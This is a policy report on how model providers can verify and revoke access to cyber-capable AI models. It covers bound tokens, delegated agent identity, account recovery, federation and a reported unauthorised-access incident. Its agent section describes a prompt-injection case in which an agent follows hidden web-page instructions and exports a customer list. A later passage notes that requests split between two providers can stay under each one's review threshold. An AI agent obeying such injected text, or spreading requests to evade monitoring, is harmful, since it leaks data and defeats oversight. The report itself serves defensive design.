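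The most effective remedy against copying is to bind each token to a private key. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) is one standard for this. The script creates a key pair, and the service that issues the token links the token to the public key. With each request, the script uses the private key to sign a short statement containing the time, the address it is calling and a fingerprint of the token. The provider checks the signature before it answers. A thief who finds the token in a log cannot use it without the private key.

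But if the private key is in an ordinary file, he may be able to steal both. Keeping the key in a protected chip prevents that, but malware on the same machine could still use the chip to sign. Binding also doesn't stop an analyst from deliberately running someone else's requests through her own script.

Even with all these protections, an unattended script cannot meet AAL3, because nobody is there to show authentication intent. The provider should record the script's requests as coming from a particular program on a particular machine, set up by an analyst who had signed in at AAL3.

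For general access, a key limited to one project with a spending cap is probably enough. For reduced safeguards, the provider should combine the remedies: a separate project for each analyst, approved addresses, and tokens that expire after 15 minutes and are bound to a private key stored in hardware. The firm cannot do all of this alone, because the provider's API has to support bound tokens.

SP 800-63 does not cover API access, but in September NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, including API tokens. NIST wrote them for federal agencies and their cloud providers, but a model provider could use them as a starting point.

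### Agents that act for an analyst

An AI agent is a program in which a model chooses its own next steps and carries them out with software tools. An analyst might use one to test a client's website overnight. The quickest way to set it up is to give the agent her own password or token, but then everything it does is logged under her name. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) describes an agent that reads a web page where an attacker has hidden instructions, a technique called prompt injection, and then exports a customer list. The records show the export as a legitimate employee's action at two in the morning.

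Agents that test security are particularly exposed to this, because they spend much of their time reading material from systems that someone else may already control.

With delegation, the agent has its own identity and a record that it acts for the analyst. An extension to OAuth, a widely used standard for letting one program act on a person's behalf, has supported this since January 2020. The extension lets one token identify both the person who delegated and the agent that is acting. Darinor reports that the OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body, recommended in an October 2025 white paper that delegation replace impersonation.

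For a model with reduced safeguards, two names are not enough. The record should contain:

- the analyst who delegated the task, and her firm
- the agent, including which run of it is acting
- the systems it may test, and the client's written permission
- the model it may use, and with which safeguards
- when its authority ends
- any other agents through which the task has passed

With this record, the example firm could block the agent if it left the client's website and started testing a hospital's network. This would be harder for the model provider, because it sees the text of a request and often cannot tell which system the resulting code will attack. Delegation also doesn't prevent prompt injection. It limits the harm to what the agent is permitted to do and shows afterwards that an agent did it, but an agent with permission to test one website can still wreck it.

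Agents can also start other agents. Each new agent should receive no more authority than the agent that started it, or a narrow task could lead to broad access after a few steps. The OAuth extension can list the earlier agents in a token, but only for information, and access is based on the current agent. Darinor calls this a delegation chain "nobody enforces yet". NIST's article mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as one way to carry the limits along the chain.

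If a provider requires the analyst to approve everything important that the agent does, and the agent interrupts her 200 times in a night, she will soon approve requests without reading them. NIST has seen this with sign-ins, where attackers sent people repeated prompts until they tapped "approve" to make the prompts stop. NIST no longer accepts that kind of prompt and requires the user to transfer a code between devices. For agents, NIST's article raises the option of approved "flight plans", which let a person review the intended actions together. The example firm could have the analyst approve a plan for each job and require new approval only for departures from it.

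### What NIST has proposed for agents

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists five areas of work: distinguishing agents from people, controlling their access, linking them to the users they act for, logging what they do, and tracking where their prompts and data came from. It suggests trying standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE.

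The paper leaves the hardest problems as questions for readers: what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do, and how to link an agent's actions to a person's authorisation.

The project will begin with agents inside an organisation that can control them, and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. This scope suits the example firm, which chooses its own agents and can inspect their logs, but is less useful to a model provider, whose customers run agents on computers the provider does not control. NIST acknowledges in its article that a service may struggle to tell an agent from a person if the user has given the agent her credentials. The FIDO Alliance, which publishes the FIDO2 specifications, is looking at authenticators for agents that would be bound to a user's identity, but this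 work is at an early stage.

Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, counts more than 600 formal responses to the proposal. NCCoE summarises them on its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page and still invites comments. NIST published a set of design principles in October (Booth, 2026, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*). NCCoE has not yet published its planned practice guide, which will include examples built in its laboratories. The concept paper contains no test results, so providers cannot use it to estimate how much misuse delegation would prevent. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that internet standards groups were still discussing how to identify agents at a recent meeting in San Francisco.

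A provider can stop customers from sharing credentials with agents without waiting for these standards. It can require the example firm to register each agent separately, name an analyst responsible for it, and give it a credential that expires when the job ends. If an agent does something it shouldn't, the firm can then cut it off without locking out the analyst.

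## Keeping accounts and approvals current

The example firm's twelve analysts have now passed an identity check, registered hardware keys and received permission to use a model. Any one of these can stop being valid without affecting the others. The identity check stops being valid if the CSP learns that an analyst used a stolen licence. Her key becomes a security risk if she loses it. Her authorisation should end when she leaves the firm, when she moves to a job that doesn't need the model, or when the firm's contract with the provider lapses. NIST has rules for the identity check and the key but leaves authorisation to the relying party, which has to end an analyst's access when she resigns, even though her identity is still genuine and her key still works.

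### How long an identity check lasts

A subscriber can ask the CSP to correct her account. Temoshok and colleagues require the CSP to validate a change to a core attribute, such as a new surname, and to notify her of every update, which helps her notice changes she didn't make. The CSP must promptly suspend or close the account if:

- the subscriber asks it to, or dies
- someone has compromised the account
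- the subscriber has broken the service's rules, or has left the account inactive for too long
- a legal order requires it
- the CSP stops operating

A change of employer is not on this list. However, a separate rule requires CSPs to invalidate the authenticators of anyone who no longer meets the CSP's eligibility requirements. If the example firm acted as its own CSP, it could make employment one of those requirements. An independent CSP would have little reason to do so, because the analyst may need the same account for her next job.

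The age of the identity check is not on the list either, so a provider that wants to repeat checks has to decide when. A provider that repeated them every year would refuse some honest people every year. It makes more sense to repeat the check after an event that casts doubt on who controls the account, such as a recovery or a suspected theft.

### Adding and replacing authenticators

Temoshok and colleagues advise CSPs to encourage subscribers to keep at least two ways of signing in. To add an authenticator, the analyst must sign in at the level where she will use it, or at her account's highest level if that is lower. If her account supports AAL3, she needs her existing hardware key to register a second one for that level, so a thief with only her password cannot register his own. The CSP must also notify her through a separate channel whenever someone adds an authenticator to her account.

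The CSP should treat a missing key as stolen. It must promptly suspend or invalidate the key, and NIST recommends that organisations set a time limit for doing so. The analyst should be able to report the loss using a single factor, such as a password, because a false report usually does less harm than a stolen key that still works. If the CSP has only suspended the key and the analyst finds it, she can sign in with another authenticator and ask the CSP to reactivate it.

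### Recovering an account

If the analyst loses every authenticator she needs, she has to recover the account. NIST recognises four methods: a code she saved at enrolment, a code the CSP sends to her, a code it sends to a trusted contact, and a repeat of identity proofing. The requirements depend on the account.

| Account | What the CSP must require for recovery |
|---|---|
| Up to AAL2, with proofing | Two codes obtained by different methods, or one code and a working authenticator, or repeated proofing |
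| AAL3, proofed at IAL1 or IAL2 | Same as above |
| AAL3, proofed at IAL3 | A match with the biometric sample the CSP took on site |

The middle row is a weak point for the example firm, because the suggested levels for reduced safeguards were IAL2 and AAL3. An analyst who needs a hardware key to sign in could recover her account with a printed code and an emailed one. An attacker who got into her mailbox and found the printout could also recover the account and register his own hardware key.

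For account recovery with reduced safeguards, the provider should therefore accept only repeated proofing. If the CSP has kept a usable copy of the analyst's documents, it can repeat just the step that links them to her. If it has deleted the images within weeks, as suggested earlier for privacy, she has to repeat the whole process. That seems acceptable, since an analyst with two hardware keys will rarely lose both.

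NIST requires the CSP to notify the subscriber of every account recovery, and to send a letter as well if the account supports AAL3. But an attacker needs only minutes to misuse a recovered account, so the harm may be done days before the letter arrives.

OpenAI addresses this with a delay. Individual Daybreak users must turn on a setting that disables recovery by email and text message. Under OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, a user who enters a valid recovery key then waits 48 hours before OpenAI unlocks the account. OpenAI's support staff cannot shorten the wait, and a user who loses every sign-in method and every recovery key may lose the account permanently. The delay gives the real owner two days to notice an attack, if an alert reaches her. It would also keep an honest analyst from working for two days, so it is worth buying her a spare key.

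### How Daybreak approval lapses

An individual can lose Daybreak approval by turning off Advanced Account Security or by no longer having a qualifying hardware key. Turning the setting back on does not restore approval. OpenAI requires the user to verify her identity again and go through a new review, after which it may refuse her. In some cases, OpenAI instead suspends access but leaves the identity check in place while she fixes her settings.

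Repeating the identity check is sensible here because the account accepts passwords and emailed codes again while the setting is off, so someone else could have taken it over.

The case is weaker when a user has only stopped paying. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user reported an email dated 7 July 2026 saying that OpenAI had removed access only because the account was no longer on an eligible paid plan. The user then got stuck trying to verify again. A lapsed subscription is not evidence about a user's identity, so a provider could restore access once the user pays, unless something else has changed.

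Users can also lose approval through the provider's mistake. In August 2026, some individuals lost access to Daybreak Blue, and OpenAI admitted a technical error in its verification process and asked them to verify again. Several of them described what happened in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*. One had used the programme for more than a month and received no warning. Another exchanged more than 20 messages with support without learning what had changed. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed no retries or appeals.

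OpenAI's notice did not describe the error. If the faulty process had approved people it should have refused, OpenAI had a good reason to withdraw access quickly. But because Daybreak Blue is the lower-risk tier, OpenAI could have given users with no other signs of fraud a few days to verify again before they lost access, and had a person review anyone who then failed. NIST requires a CSP that suspends an account to tell the subscriber why it did so and how to challenge a mistake. A model provider should do the same when it withdraws an approval.

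### An analyst resigns at 9:00

Suppose the example firm has Daybreak Red for testing its own network. An analyst signs in at 8:30 and resigns at 9:00, and the firm ends her employment at once. She has her own API project with two keys. One is personal, and the other belongs to a service account, which is an identity for a program rather than a person. Her overnight script uses the service account's key.

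She also has Daybreak Blue as an individual, on a personal account. This could easily happen, because Advanced Account Security isn't available on company-managed accounts. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a forum user reported that OpenAI support had suggested switching to a personal email address for this reason.

The firm can notify OpenAI automatically through SCIM, a standard that lets a staff directory send updates to other services when people join, leave or change teams. OpenAI says most directories sync every 30 to 40 minutes, though some, such as Okta, sync immediately. It also says nobody can force a sync. The table assumes a 40-minute delay with automatic notice. For the case without it, the table assumes the administrator hears about the resignation at 17:00 and removes her then.

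| What still works at 9:00 | Who must act | Exposure with automatic notice | Exposure without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her hardware key and open session in the firm's workspace | A workspace administrator, if there is no automatic notice | Up to 40 minutes | 8 hours |
| Her personal API key | An owner of the firm's API organisation, if there is no automatic notice | Up to 40 minutes | 8 hours |
| The service account's key | An owner of the API organisation | Until the owner deletes it | Until the owner deletes it |
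| Daybreak Blue on her personal account | OpenAI or the analyst | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

At ten requests a second, a script could send 24,000 requests in 40 minutes and 288,000 in eight hours. If an agent uses 15-minute tokens, the last token could extend either period by up to 15 minutes.

A 40-person firm may not be able to get automatic notice, because OpenAI offers SCIM only for Enterprise and Edu workspaces and for API organisations on custom or unlimited billing plans. The firm would also have to set up SCIM separately for its workspace and its API organisation. If it connected only the workspace, her personal API key would keep working after she lost access to ChatGPT.

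OpenAI requires Daybreak Red customers to use single sign-on, in which staff sign in through the firm's own system. Disabling her account there stops new sign-ins but does not necessarily end the session she opened at 8:30. Temoshok and colleagues treat the sessions at the identity provider and the relying party as independent, so at AAL3 her session could last until 20:30. Removing her from the workspace is more effective because OpenAI then revokes her access to it immediately. If a separate company runs the sign-in system, the delay also depends on how quickly that company passes on the news.

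The service account's key is the easiest to forget. Anthropic's *Admin API* explains that a personal key stops working when the firm removes its owner, but a service account's key keeps working after its creator leaves. *Project service accounts*, an unofficial copy of OpenAI's API reference, describes the same difference. This keeps an overnight job from failing when somebody resigns. But that person may have kept a copy of the key, and some of Anthropic's keys never expire.

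The firm can protect itself fastest by having an API organisation owner turn off Daybreak for her whole project. According to OpenAI, the change takes up to about 15 minutes, so if the owner acts at 9:05, neither key should give reduced safeguards after about 9:20. The owner can then delete both keys, which would otherwise still work with ordinary safeguards. Turning off Daybreak is easy here because she has her own project, whereas in a shared project it would interrupt the other eleven analysts.

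The firm has no control over her personal account, and OpenAI may have no reason to act, since it approved her as an individual. If she qualified partly because of her job, the provider should record that and ask her to confirm it periodically. Her account with an independent CSP can stay open because her identity has not changed. If she had downloaded model weights, none of these steps would affect her copy.

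### Approvals that need an end date

Automatic notice works less well when an analyst changes jobs within the firm, such as from testing to sales, because the staff directory still lists her as an employee. The firm should therefore tie access to membership of the testing team, so that she loses access when she changes teams.

Other changes never appear in the staff directory, such as the end of a client's permission to test a website or a change in the foreign analyst's residence status. The provider should store an end date with each fact that could expire, and ask for new evidence before that date.

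It can also require the firm to confirm its list of users every 90 days, and can suspend anyone the firm does not confirm. If the firm forgets to report a resignation, the former analyst keeps her access for at most 90 days.

### Signs of misuse

Providers can look for signs that someone else is using an analyst's account. Temoshok and colleagues suggest monitoring the timing and speed of requests, the device and browser, the location, the network address, and how a person types. Because most of this information is sensitive, the organisation must include it in its privacy assessment. If something looks wrong, the organisation should ask the user to sign in again, end the session or alert its staff.

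Asking her to sign in again works against a thief who has taken over her session but lacks her key. It does nothing if the analyst herself is selling attack code. She still has her key and PIN, and if the provider repeats the identity check, she can pass that too. The provider has to look at what she does with the model. For an account with reduced safeguards, it should review:

- requests to attack a system that no client has given permission to test
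- use that continues after a client's permission has ended
- a sudden rise in requests after an account recovery or the addition of a new key
- thousands of similar questions that could serve as training data for another model
- unusually heavy use shortly before an analyst leaves

None of these signs proves misuse. A large new contract would also produce a sudden rise in requests, and an analyst might work late to finish her projects before she leaves. The provider should ask the firm for the client's written permission and have a person compare it with the requests. In the meantime, the provider can return the analyst to ordinary safeguards, which still allow most of her work.

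The provider should quickly tell the firm about any action against one of its analysts, because she may also have access to other providers' models and to clients' systems. Anthropic lets organisations register for automatic messages about enforcement actions against their users. But if the provider suspects that the firm's managers are involved, it should finish its review before telling them.

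## Letting several model providers and cloud platforms rely on one enrolment

The example firm's analysts may want models from several providers, because no single model is best at everything. If five providers each check identities, twelve analysts have to pass 60 checks. At the 8% refusal rate assumed earlier, about five of those checks would wrongly fail. If all five providers accepted the same enrolment, each analyst would need only one check, and about one of the twelve checks would wrongly fail.

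The federation volume of NIST's guidelines, SP 800-63C (Temoshok et al.), lets an identity provider hold agreements with many relying parties at once, so it is wrong to object that the guidelines assume a single relying party. However, at the higher federation levels, each assertion can name only one relying party as its recipient. Each relying party also sets its own assurance levels according to the risk from its own service. The limit on recipients is a sensible precaution that has few drawbacks. Leaving each provider to set its own levels is a bigger problem for AI models, because one provider's mistake can harm people who have no dealings with any of the providers.

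### From one enrolment to five accounts

Suppose an independent CSP has proofed an analyst and also acts as her identity provider. Under NIST's *General-Purpose IdPs*, a chapter of the federation volume, she would reach her first model provider like this:

1. The identity provider and the model provider make a trust agreement. It sets out which subscribers it covers, which assurance levels the model provider accepts, which personal details it receives and why, and how long each party keeps them. It must also describe how the CSP proofs people, including any exceptions it makes.
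2. The two companies exchange identifiers and cryptographic keys, so that each can recognise the other.
3. The analyst opens the model provider's sign-in page, which sends her to the identity provider.
4. She signs in there with her hardware key.
5. The identity provider signs an assertion that names its intended recipient and gives the time of her sign-in and an expiry time. The assertion or the trust agreement also states the IAL, AAL and FAL.
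6. The model provider checks the assertion, matches it to its own account for her, and opens a session.

When she moves to a second provider, she may not need to touch her key again, because her session with the identity provider is still open. The identity provider creates a new assertion, which shows that she last signed in, say, 30 minutes ago. The second provider can ask for a fresh sign-in before it allows requests for attack code.

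Each model provider keeps its own account for her and records what she may do. It can close that account while her identity remains valid and her other four accounts stay open. It must also check the assurance levels it receives. If neither the assertion nor the agreement states an IAL, the provider must not assume even IAL1.

If five model providers each accept four identity providers, they need 20 separate agreements. NIST's *Common Federation Requirements* describes an alternative in which a body called a federation authority runs one agreement for everyone, so each of the nine companies joins once. The authority vets companies when they join and must re-evaluate them periodically.

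### What each federation level requires

The table is based on NIST's *Federation Assurance Level (FAL)*.

| | FAL1 | FAL2 | FAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients of one assertion | Several allowed, one recommended | One | One |
| Trust agreement | The subscriber can create it by choosing to sign in | The companies make it beforehand | The companies make it beforehand |
| Protection against injected assertions | Recommended | Required | Required |
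| Exchange of identifiers | Automatic or manual | Automatic or manual | Manual |
| What the subscriber presents | The assertion | The assertion | The assertion and an authenticator that the relying party checks |

The rule on recipients limits what a thief can do with a stolen assertion. Suppose an FAL1 assertion names all five model providers. Each provider must refuse to accept it twice, but a thief who steals it from the first provider might present it to the other four before the analyst does. At FAL2, the stolen assertion would name only the first provider, so the other four would reject it. The only drawback is that the identity provider's software has to create five assertions instead of one.

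At FAL3, each model provider also checks an authenticator itself, and the analyst can use the same hardware key with all five. An attacker who takes over the identity provider could forge assertions about her but could not sign in as her without the key. FAL3 does not help if the CSP has enrolled an impostor, since he has his own hardware key.

A federation proxy, an intermediary that passes sign-ins between companies, can make it easier to connect many systems. The whole route then has the lowest federation assurance level (FAL) of any connection along it. If an identity provider connects to the proxy at FAL1, a model provider gets FAL1 however well it secures its own connection.

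### Linking an analyst's accounts

If all five model providers knew the analyst by the same account number, they could combine their records of what she does. To discourage this, Temoshok and colleagues recommend technical measures such as pairwise pseudonymous identifiers. The identity provider gives each relying party a different, unguessable identifier for the analyst that reveals nothing about her.

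These identifiers give little protection if the providers also receive her name or email address, because they can match those instead. A provider that screens customers against sanctions lists needs a name and date of birth. The CSP could do the screening and send only the result, but the provider would then depend on how well the CSP does it.

Several relying parties can share one identifier if they meet all of these conditions:

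- the trust agreement provides for it
- the party that controls the release of her details knows and consents
- the relying parties have a demonstrable relationship that creates an operational need, such as common ownership
- every relying party in the group agrees

In a company, the organisation usually gives consent, so the example firm could agree on behalf of its analysts. Competing model providers would have more trouble meeting the third condition. They could argue that they need to detect misuse spread across several models, but NIST's examples, common ownership and a shared security system, suggest a closer relationship than competitors usually have.

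The identity provider handles every sign-in, so it can track the analyst no matter which identifiers it issues. Its records might show that all twelve analysts began using a cybersecurity model in the same week, which could reveal that a client had been attacked. NIST restricts what the identity provider may do with such records, and a firm that handles confidential incidents should ask how soon the provider deletes them.

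### Telling other companies that an account has changed

Suppose the CSP discovers that someone posing as an analyst enrolled with a stolen licence. It closes his account, but his open sessions and API keys at five model providers may keep working, as they could for the analyst who resigned.

Shared signals are messages that companies send each other outside the sign-in process. Temoshok and colleagues recommend, but generally do not require, that an identity provider send one when it suspends or closes an account, suspects the account is compromised, or changes the account's details or authenticators. An identity provider that closes an account for suspected fraud must tell the relying party the reason, but only if their trust agreement provides for this.

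A model provider should also warn the identity provider if it suspects that a thief has taken over an analyst's account. The identity provider must then review what the account has done. If it confirms the suspicion, it must alert every other relying party where someone used the account during the period of the suspected takeover.

For models with reduced safeguards, the trust agreement should require these signals and set deadlines. The identity provider could have five minutes to send a warning, and the model provider another 15 to end the session and disable the account's API keys.

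The signals work less well against an analyst who uses her real identity to obtain attack code and sell it. Under NIST's rules, a model provider may report a subscriber's activities to the identity provider only to deal with fraud or a security incident related to the identity service, unless the law requires more. The model provider can still signal that it has closed her account, but the identity provider would find nothing wrong with her identity or key. It would therefore have no compromise to report, and the other four model providers would probably hear nothing.

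### How one careless provider affects everyone

A model provider that follows NIST's method for choosing assurance levels must consider the harm to outsiders, such as a hospital that an impostor might attack using the provider's model. But the provider has no reason to consider what happens if it rejects the impostor and he applies to a competitor.

Suppose an impostor applies to five providers whose models are equally useful to him. Four of them each have a 1% chance of wrongly admitting him, and the fifth has a 20% chance. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one admits him is 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.80 = 23%.

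If all four careful providers halve their error rates, the chance falls only to 22%, but if the careless one halves its rate, the chance falls to 14%. The careful providers could therefore spend a lot on identity checks and barely reduce the danger to the hospital.

The careless provider may have little incentive to improve. Stricter checks cost it money and drive away customers, while most of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. The problem is less serious when one provider's model is much more capable than the rest, because an impostor who wants that capability has to get past that provider's checks.

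NIST requires a federation authority to check that CSPs proof people properly, that identity providers send valid assertions, and that relying parties handle personal data properly. It does not require the authority to check whether a relying party gives dangerous capabilities to the wrong people, since authorisation is outside the guidelines. An authority that did only what NIST requires could therefore approve a careless provider that accepts IAL1 for a model that writes attack code.

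The providers could close this gap by agreeing on minimum levels for each kind of access. For models with reduced safeguards, they could adopt the levels suggested earlier: IAL2 with confirmation from the employer, AAL3 and FAL3. Any provider could require more. People who don't meet the minimum could still get access through a provider that refused to join, so a voluntary agreement works only if it covers nearly every company with a comparable model.

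### One check or five

A shared check prevents a hostile applicant from seeking out the provider with the weakest check, but it also makes each error more serious. Now suppose all five providers are equally careful, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly admitting a hostile applicant.

| | Five separate checks | One shared check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one provider admits him | 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% | 5% |
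| Chance that all five admit him | 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3.2 million | 5% |
| Average number of providers that admit him | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Whether a shared check is safer than separate ones depends on what the attacker wants. If he needs one capable model to write code for an attack, a shared check cuts his chance of success by more than three-quarters. If he wants to copy all five models by training on their answers, he gets the same amount on average either way, but a shared check makes him far more likely to get everything at once.

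Assuming independence probably makes separate checks look worse than they are. Anthropic and OpenAI already use the same vendor, Persona, and a forged licence that gets past it once may well get past it again. If the five providers always made the same mistakes, separate checks would also admit him 5% of the time. The real figure is probably between 5% and 23%, so sharing would help less than the table suggests.

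A shared CSP would also attract more determined attackers, because bribing one of its staff could give access to five models instead of one. However, sharing would make a stricter identity check practical. Few analysts would travel to five on-site meetings, but most could manage one, so providers that share an enrolment could reasonably ask for IAL3 where each alone would settle for IAL2.

### Daybreak on Amazon Bedrock

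OpenAI and Amazon already share part of an access decision. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs models from several companies on its Amazon Bedrock service. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) announced in August that Bedrock customers could use both tiers of Daybreak.

The customer first enrols with OpenAI. Once approved, it asks its AWS account team for access, according to AWS's *Daybreak Red*. OpenAI lists Bedrock identifiers only for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Cyber, so a firm that needs the newer GPT-6 Cyber probably has to use OpenAI's own service.

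OpenAI and AWS are sharing an authorisation decision. AWS requires OpenAI to approve the customer, and the customer's own AWS settings then control which staff and programs can reach the model. This is not federation in NIST's sense, because the companies do not describe OpenAI signing the analysts in or sending AWS assertions about them.

OpenAI approves the customer but does not see what the customer does on Bedrock. AWS (2026) promises that customers need not share data with OpenAI and that AWS's own operators cannot read requests or answers while the model is running. Automated classifiers look for abuse. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days and does not pass it to the model's developer. Eligible customers can ask AWS to keep nothing. AWS can suspend a customer that breaks the rules.

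For the example firm, this means one fewer company handles details of its clients' unfixed vulnerabilities. But it also makes misuse easier to hide. Suppose the firm has access both through Amazon's Bedrock and directly from OpenAI, and Amazon and OpenAI each investigate anyone who sends them more than 1,000 requests for attack code in a day. A dishonest analyst could send 900 to each, or 1,800 in total, without triggering an investigation.

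Anthropic at first chose the opposite arrangement. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that customers who wanted Fable 5 or Mythos 5 on Bedrock had to let Anthropic receive their prompts and the model's answers, which Anthropic kept for 30 days and people could review. AWS's *Data retention* now calls that arrangement a legacy option. For most customers, AWS instead keeps all Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days, and its own staff may review anything the classifiers flag.

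AWS staff may review suspicious requests to Fable 5, a general model with strong safeguards, but AWS describes only automated processing for Daybreak Red, which refuses far less. This is rather odd, because human review seems more valuable for Daybreak Red, which is more likely to answer a dangerous request.

OpenAI and AWS could monitor customers better without sharing customers' prompts. If AWS confirms misuse, it could send OpenAI the customer's identifier, the type of misuse and the date. OpenAI could then review the customer's direct access too. OpenAI also needs to tell AWS promptly when it withdraws an approval. OpenAI's announcement and AWS's page on the model do not describe a process for this, though the companies' contract may cover it. AWS's setup instructions use a long-term API key, so a customer that has lost its approval could keep using the model until AWS blocks its access.

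### Comparing the designs

Model providers could share enrolment, share information about refusals, or keep everything separate.

| Design | Security | Privacy | Competition law | Power to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | An impostor can try every provider | Several companies may hold copies of her documents | Low risk, because each provider decides alone | A refusal affects one provider |
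| Shared accredited CSP | One stricter check, but one error can open every model | One set of documents, but the CSP may see every sign-in | Moderate risk, lower if any provider can join on equal terms | The CSP can shut an applicant out of every model |
| Wallet | Same initial check, but harder to withdraw | The CSP need not know which models she uses | Similar to a shared CSP | Similar to a shared CSP |
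| Shared list of refusals | Stops a known abuser from moving to another provider under the same name | Spreads damaging claims about named people | High risk, because it can resemble a boycott | One provider's mistake can spread to all |

For models with reduced safeguards, the best choice is probably a shared enrolment with agreed minimum levels, while each provider decides what an analyst may do. *xChk* (MacGuire, 2026) describes a working identity provider built on a similar division. Users collect different kinds of evidence, such as a government ID check or a company sign-in, and choose what to show each relying party, which applies its own rule about what is sufficient. The system also checks the relying party before releasing the user's evidence, which would help protect analysts from a fake model provider.

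MacGuire documents only one relying party, so the system does not show whether competing AI companies would accept each other's arrangements. It also lets a careless provider ask for very little evidence, so the minimum levels are needed.

### Wallets and withdrawal

A wallet gives the analyst more privacy than a shared identity provider does, because she presents the CSP's signed package of her details to each model provider herself. Temoshok and colleagues allow a relying party to decide to trust a CSP based on published information, without the CSP knowing that the relying party exists.

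The same privacy makes it harder to withdraw a package. If the CSP learns that it enrolled an impostor, it cannot warn model providers it doesn't know about. If its packages expired after seven days, the impostor could use his current one for at most another week, but a week is too long when the risk is attack code. The providers should therefore also check a list of withdrawn packages at every sign-in. If they download the whole list, the CSP does not learn whose package they are checking.

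A wallet does not by itself stop model providers from comparing records either. The CSP's signature on each package is distinctive, so two providers that receive the same package can use the signature to match their records. The CSP can prevent this by issuing a batch of packages with different signatures, one for each provider. For most of the example firm's work, a shared identity provider is probably the better choice, because its signals can reach every provider quickly and the firm already has to tell the providers who its analysts are.

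### Lists of refused applicants

A shared list could stop an analyst banned for selling attack code from moving to another provider. But providers should not list everyone who fails an identity check, because in the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, about 94% of the people on such a list would be honest.

Even a ban can be a mistake, as OpenAI's withdrawal of Daybreak Blue from some users showed. A shared list should therefore contain only misuse that a person has reviewed and confirmed, and each entry should give the type of misuse, the date and an expiry date. A provider that finds a match should investigate rather than automatically refuse access.

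American banks have long had a system similar to a shared list of AI refusals. ChexSystems collects reports of mishandled bank accounts and generally keeps them for five years. Federal law lets consumers see their file and dispute errors, and a bank that refuses someone because of a report must tell them so. People on a list of AI refusals should have the same rights, whether or not that law covers them.

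Such a list would need its own rules and legal basis. The providers could not simply run it through an identity service's shared signals, because NIST limits the reporting of a subscriber's activities.

### Competition law and the power to exclude

Competitors that agree not to deal with someone may violate American antitrust law. Two Supreme Court cases show roughly where the limits are. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the court allowed cement companies to exchange information that helped them avoid fraud by customers. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), it ruled against the exchange, which had made its members cut their direct wires to a Texas securities dealer without telling him why or giving him a chance to respond.

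Model providers therefore take less risk if they share facts about misuse but decide separately how to respond. They should also tell the applicant what the allegation is and let her answer it. Agreed minimum levels also carry some risk, because large companies could set them so high that a new competitor could not afford to comply. An independent body should set the levels, publish the reasons, and admit any provider or CSP that meets them.

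A shared CSP can shut people out of several models even if the model providers never agreed to exclude them. If it wrongly refuses an analyst, she loses access to five models at once and may lose her job. NIST requires the relying party to give subscribers a way to start a complaint with the identity provider or the CSP, because subscribers may not know that another company is involved. Model providers should offer the same to applicants who never got an account.

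Accrediting a second credential service provider (CSP) gives honest applicants another chance if the first wrongly refuses them. If each CSP wrongly refuses 8% of honest applicants and their errors are independent, only 0.64% would be refused by both. A second attempt also raises an impostor's chance of admission from 5% to 9.75%. The CSPs could reduce that chance by telling each other about confirmed impostors. Temoshok and colleagues allow CSPs to share information to prevent fraud if the trust agreement sets the terms and the CSPs assess the privacy risk. An applicant refused only because of a blurry selfie should start at the second CSP with a clean record.

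## Controlling access that passes to contractors, resellers and end customers

In NIST's model, a transaction ends when the relying party opens a session for the subscriber. Someone who signs in to claim a benefit is usually the only person who uses that session, but a company that gets access to a frontier model often wants it for other people. It may build a product on the model, resell access, let several staff use one account, or run a shared environment where contractors work. The company then decides who can use the model, although the model provider has assessed the company only as a user.

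The risk depends largely on how freely the people downstream can instruct the model. Someone who buys resold API access can ask it anything. A customer of an accounting product may only be able to press a button that summarises an invoice, and a client of the example firm receives a report without using the model.

### The Claude Mythos Preview incident

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it initially limited to about 50 organisations in Project Glasswing. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group on the chat service Discord had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The group collected information about unreleased AI models.

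The National Security Agency and a Commerce Department AI centre reportedly also had access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic also uses outside contractors to evaluate its models, and one member of the Discord group reportedly worked for one. The group combined that person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup, to find the model.

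Anthropic confirmed much less than this. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The rest comes from Bloomberg, which relied on an unnamed source, screenshots and a live demonstration. The source said the group had avoided cybersecurity tasks and could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

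Press accounts differ on how much the contractor's employee did. SiliconANGLE reports that the group used the employee's credentials. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* emphasizes a correct guess about the model's online location more, and says only that the employee appears to have helped.

When Jungco described the case in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, the vendor's name was not public and the investigation was still open. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that the company had found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos models. That fits the claim that the group avoided attacks, but it does not confirm the rest of Bloomberg's account.

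### Which NIST steps would have helped

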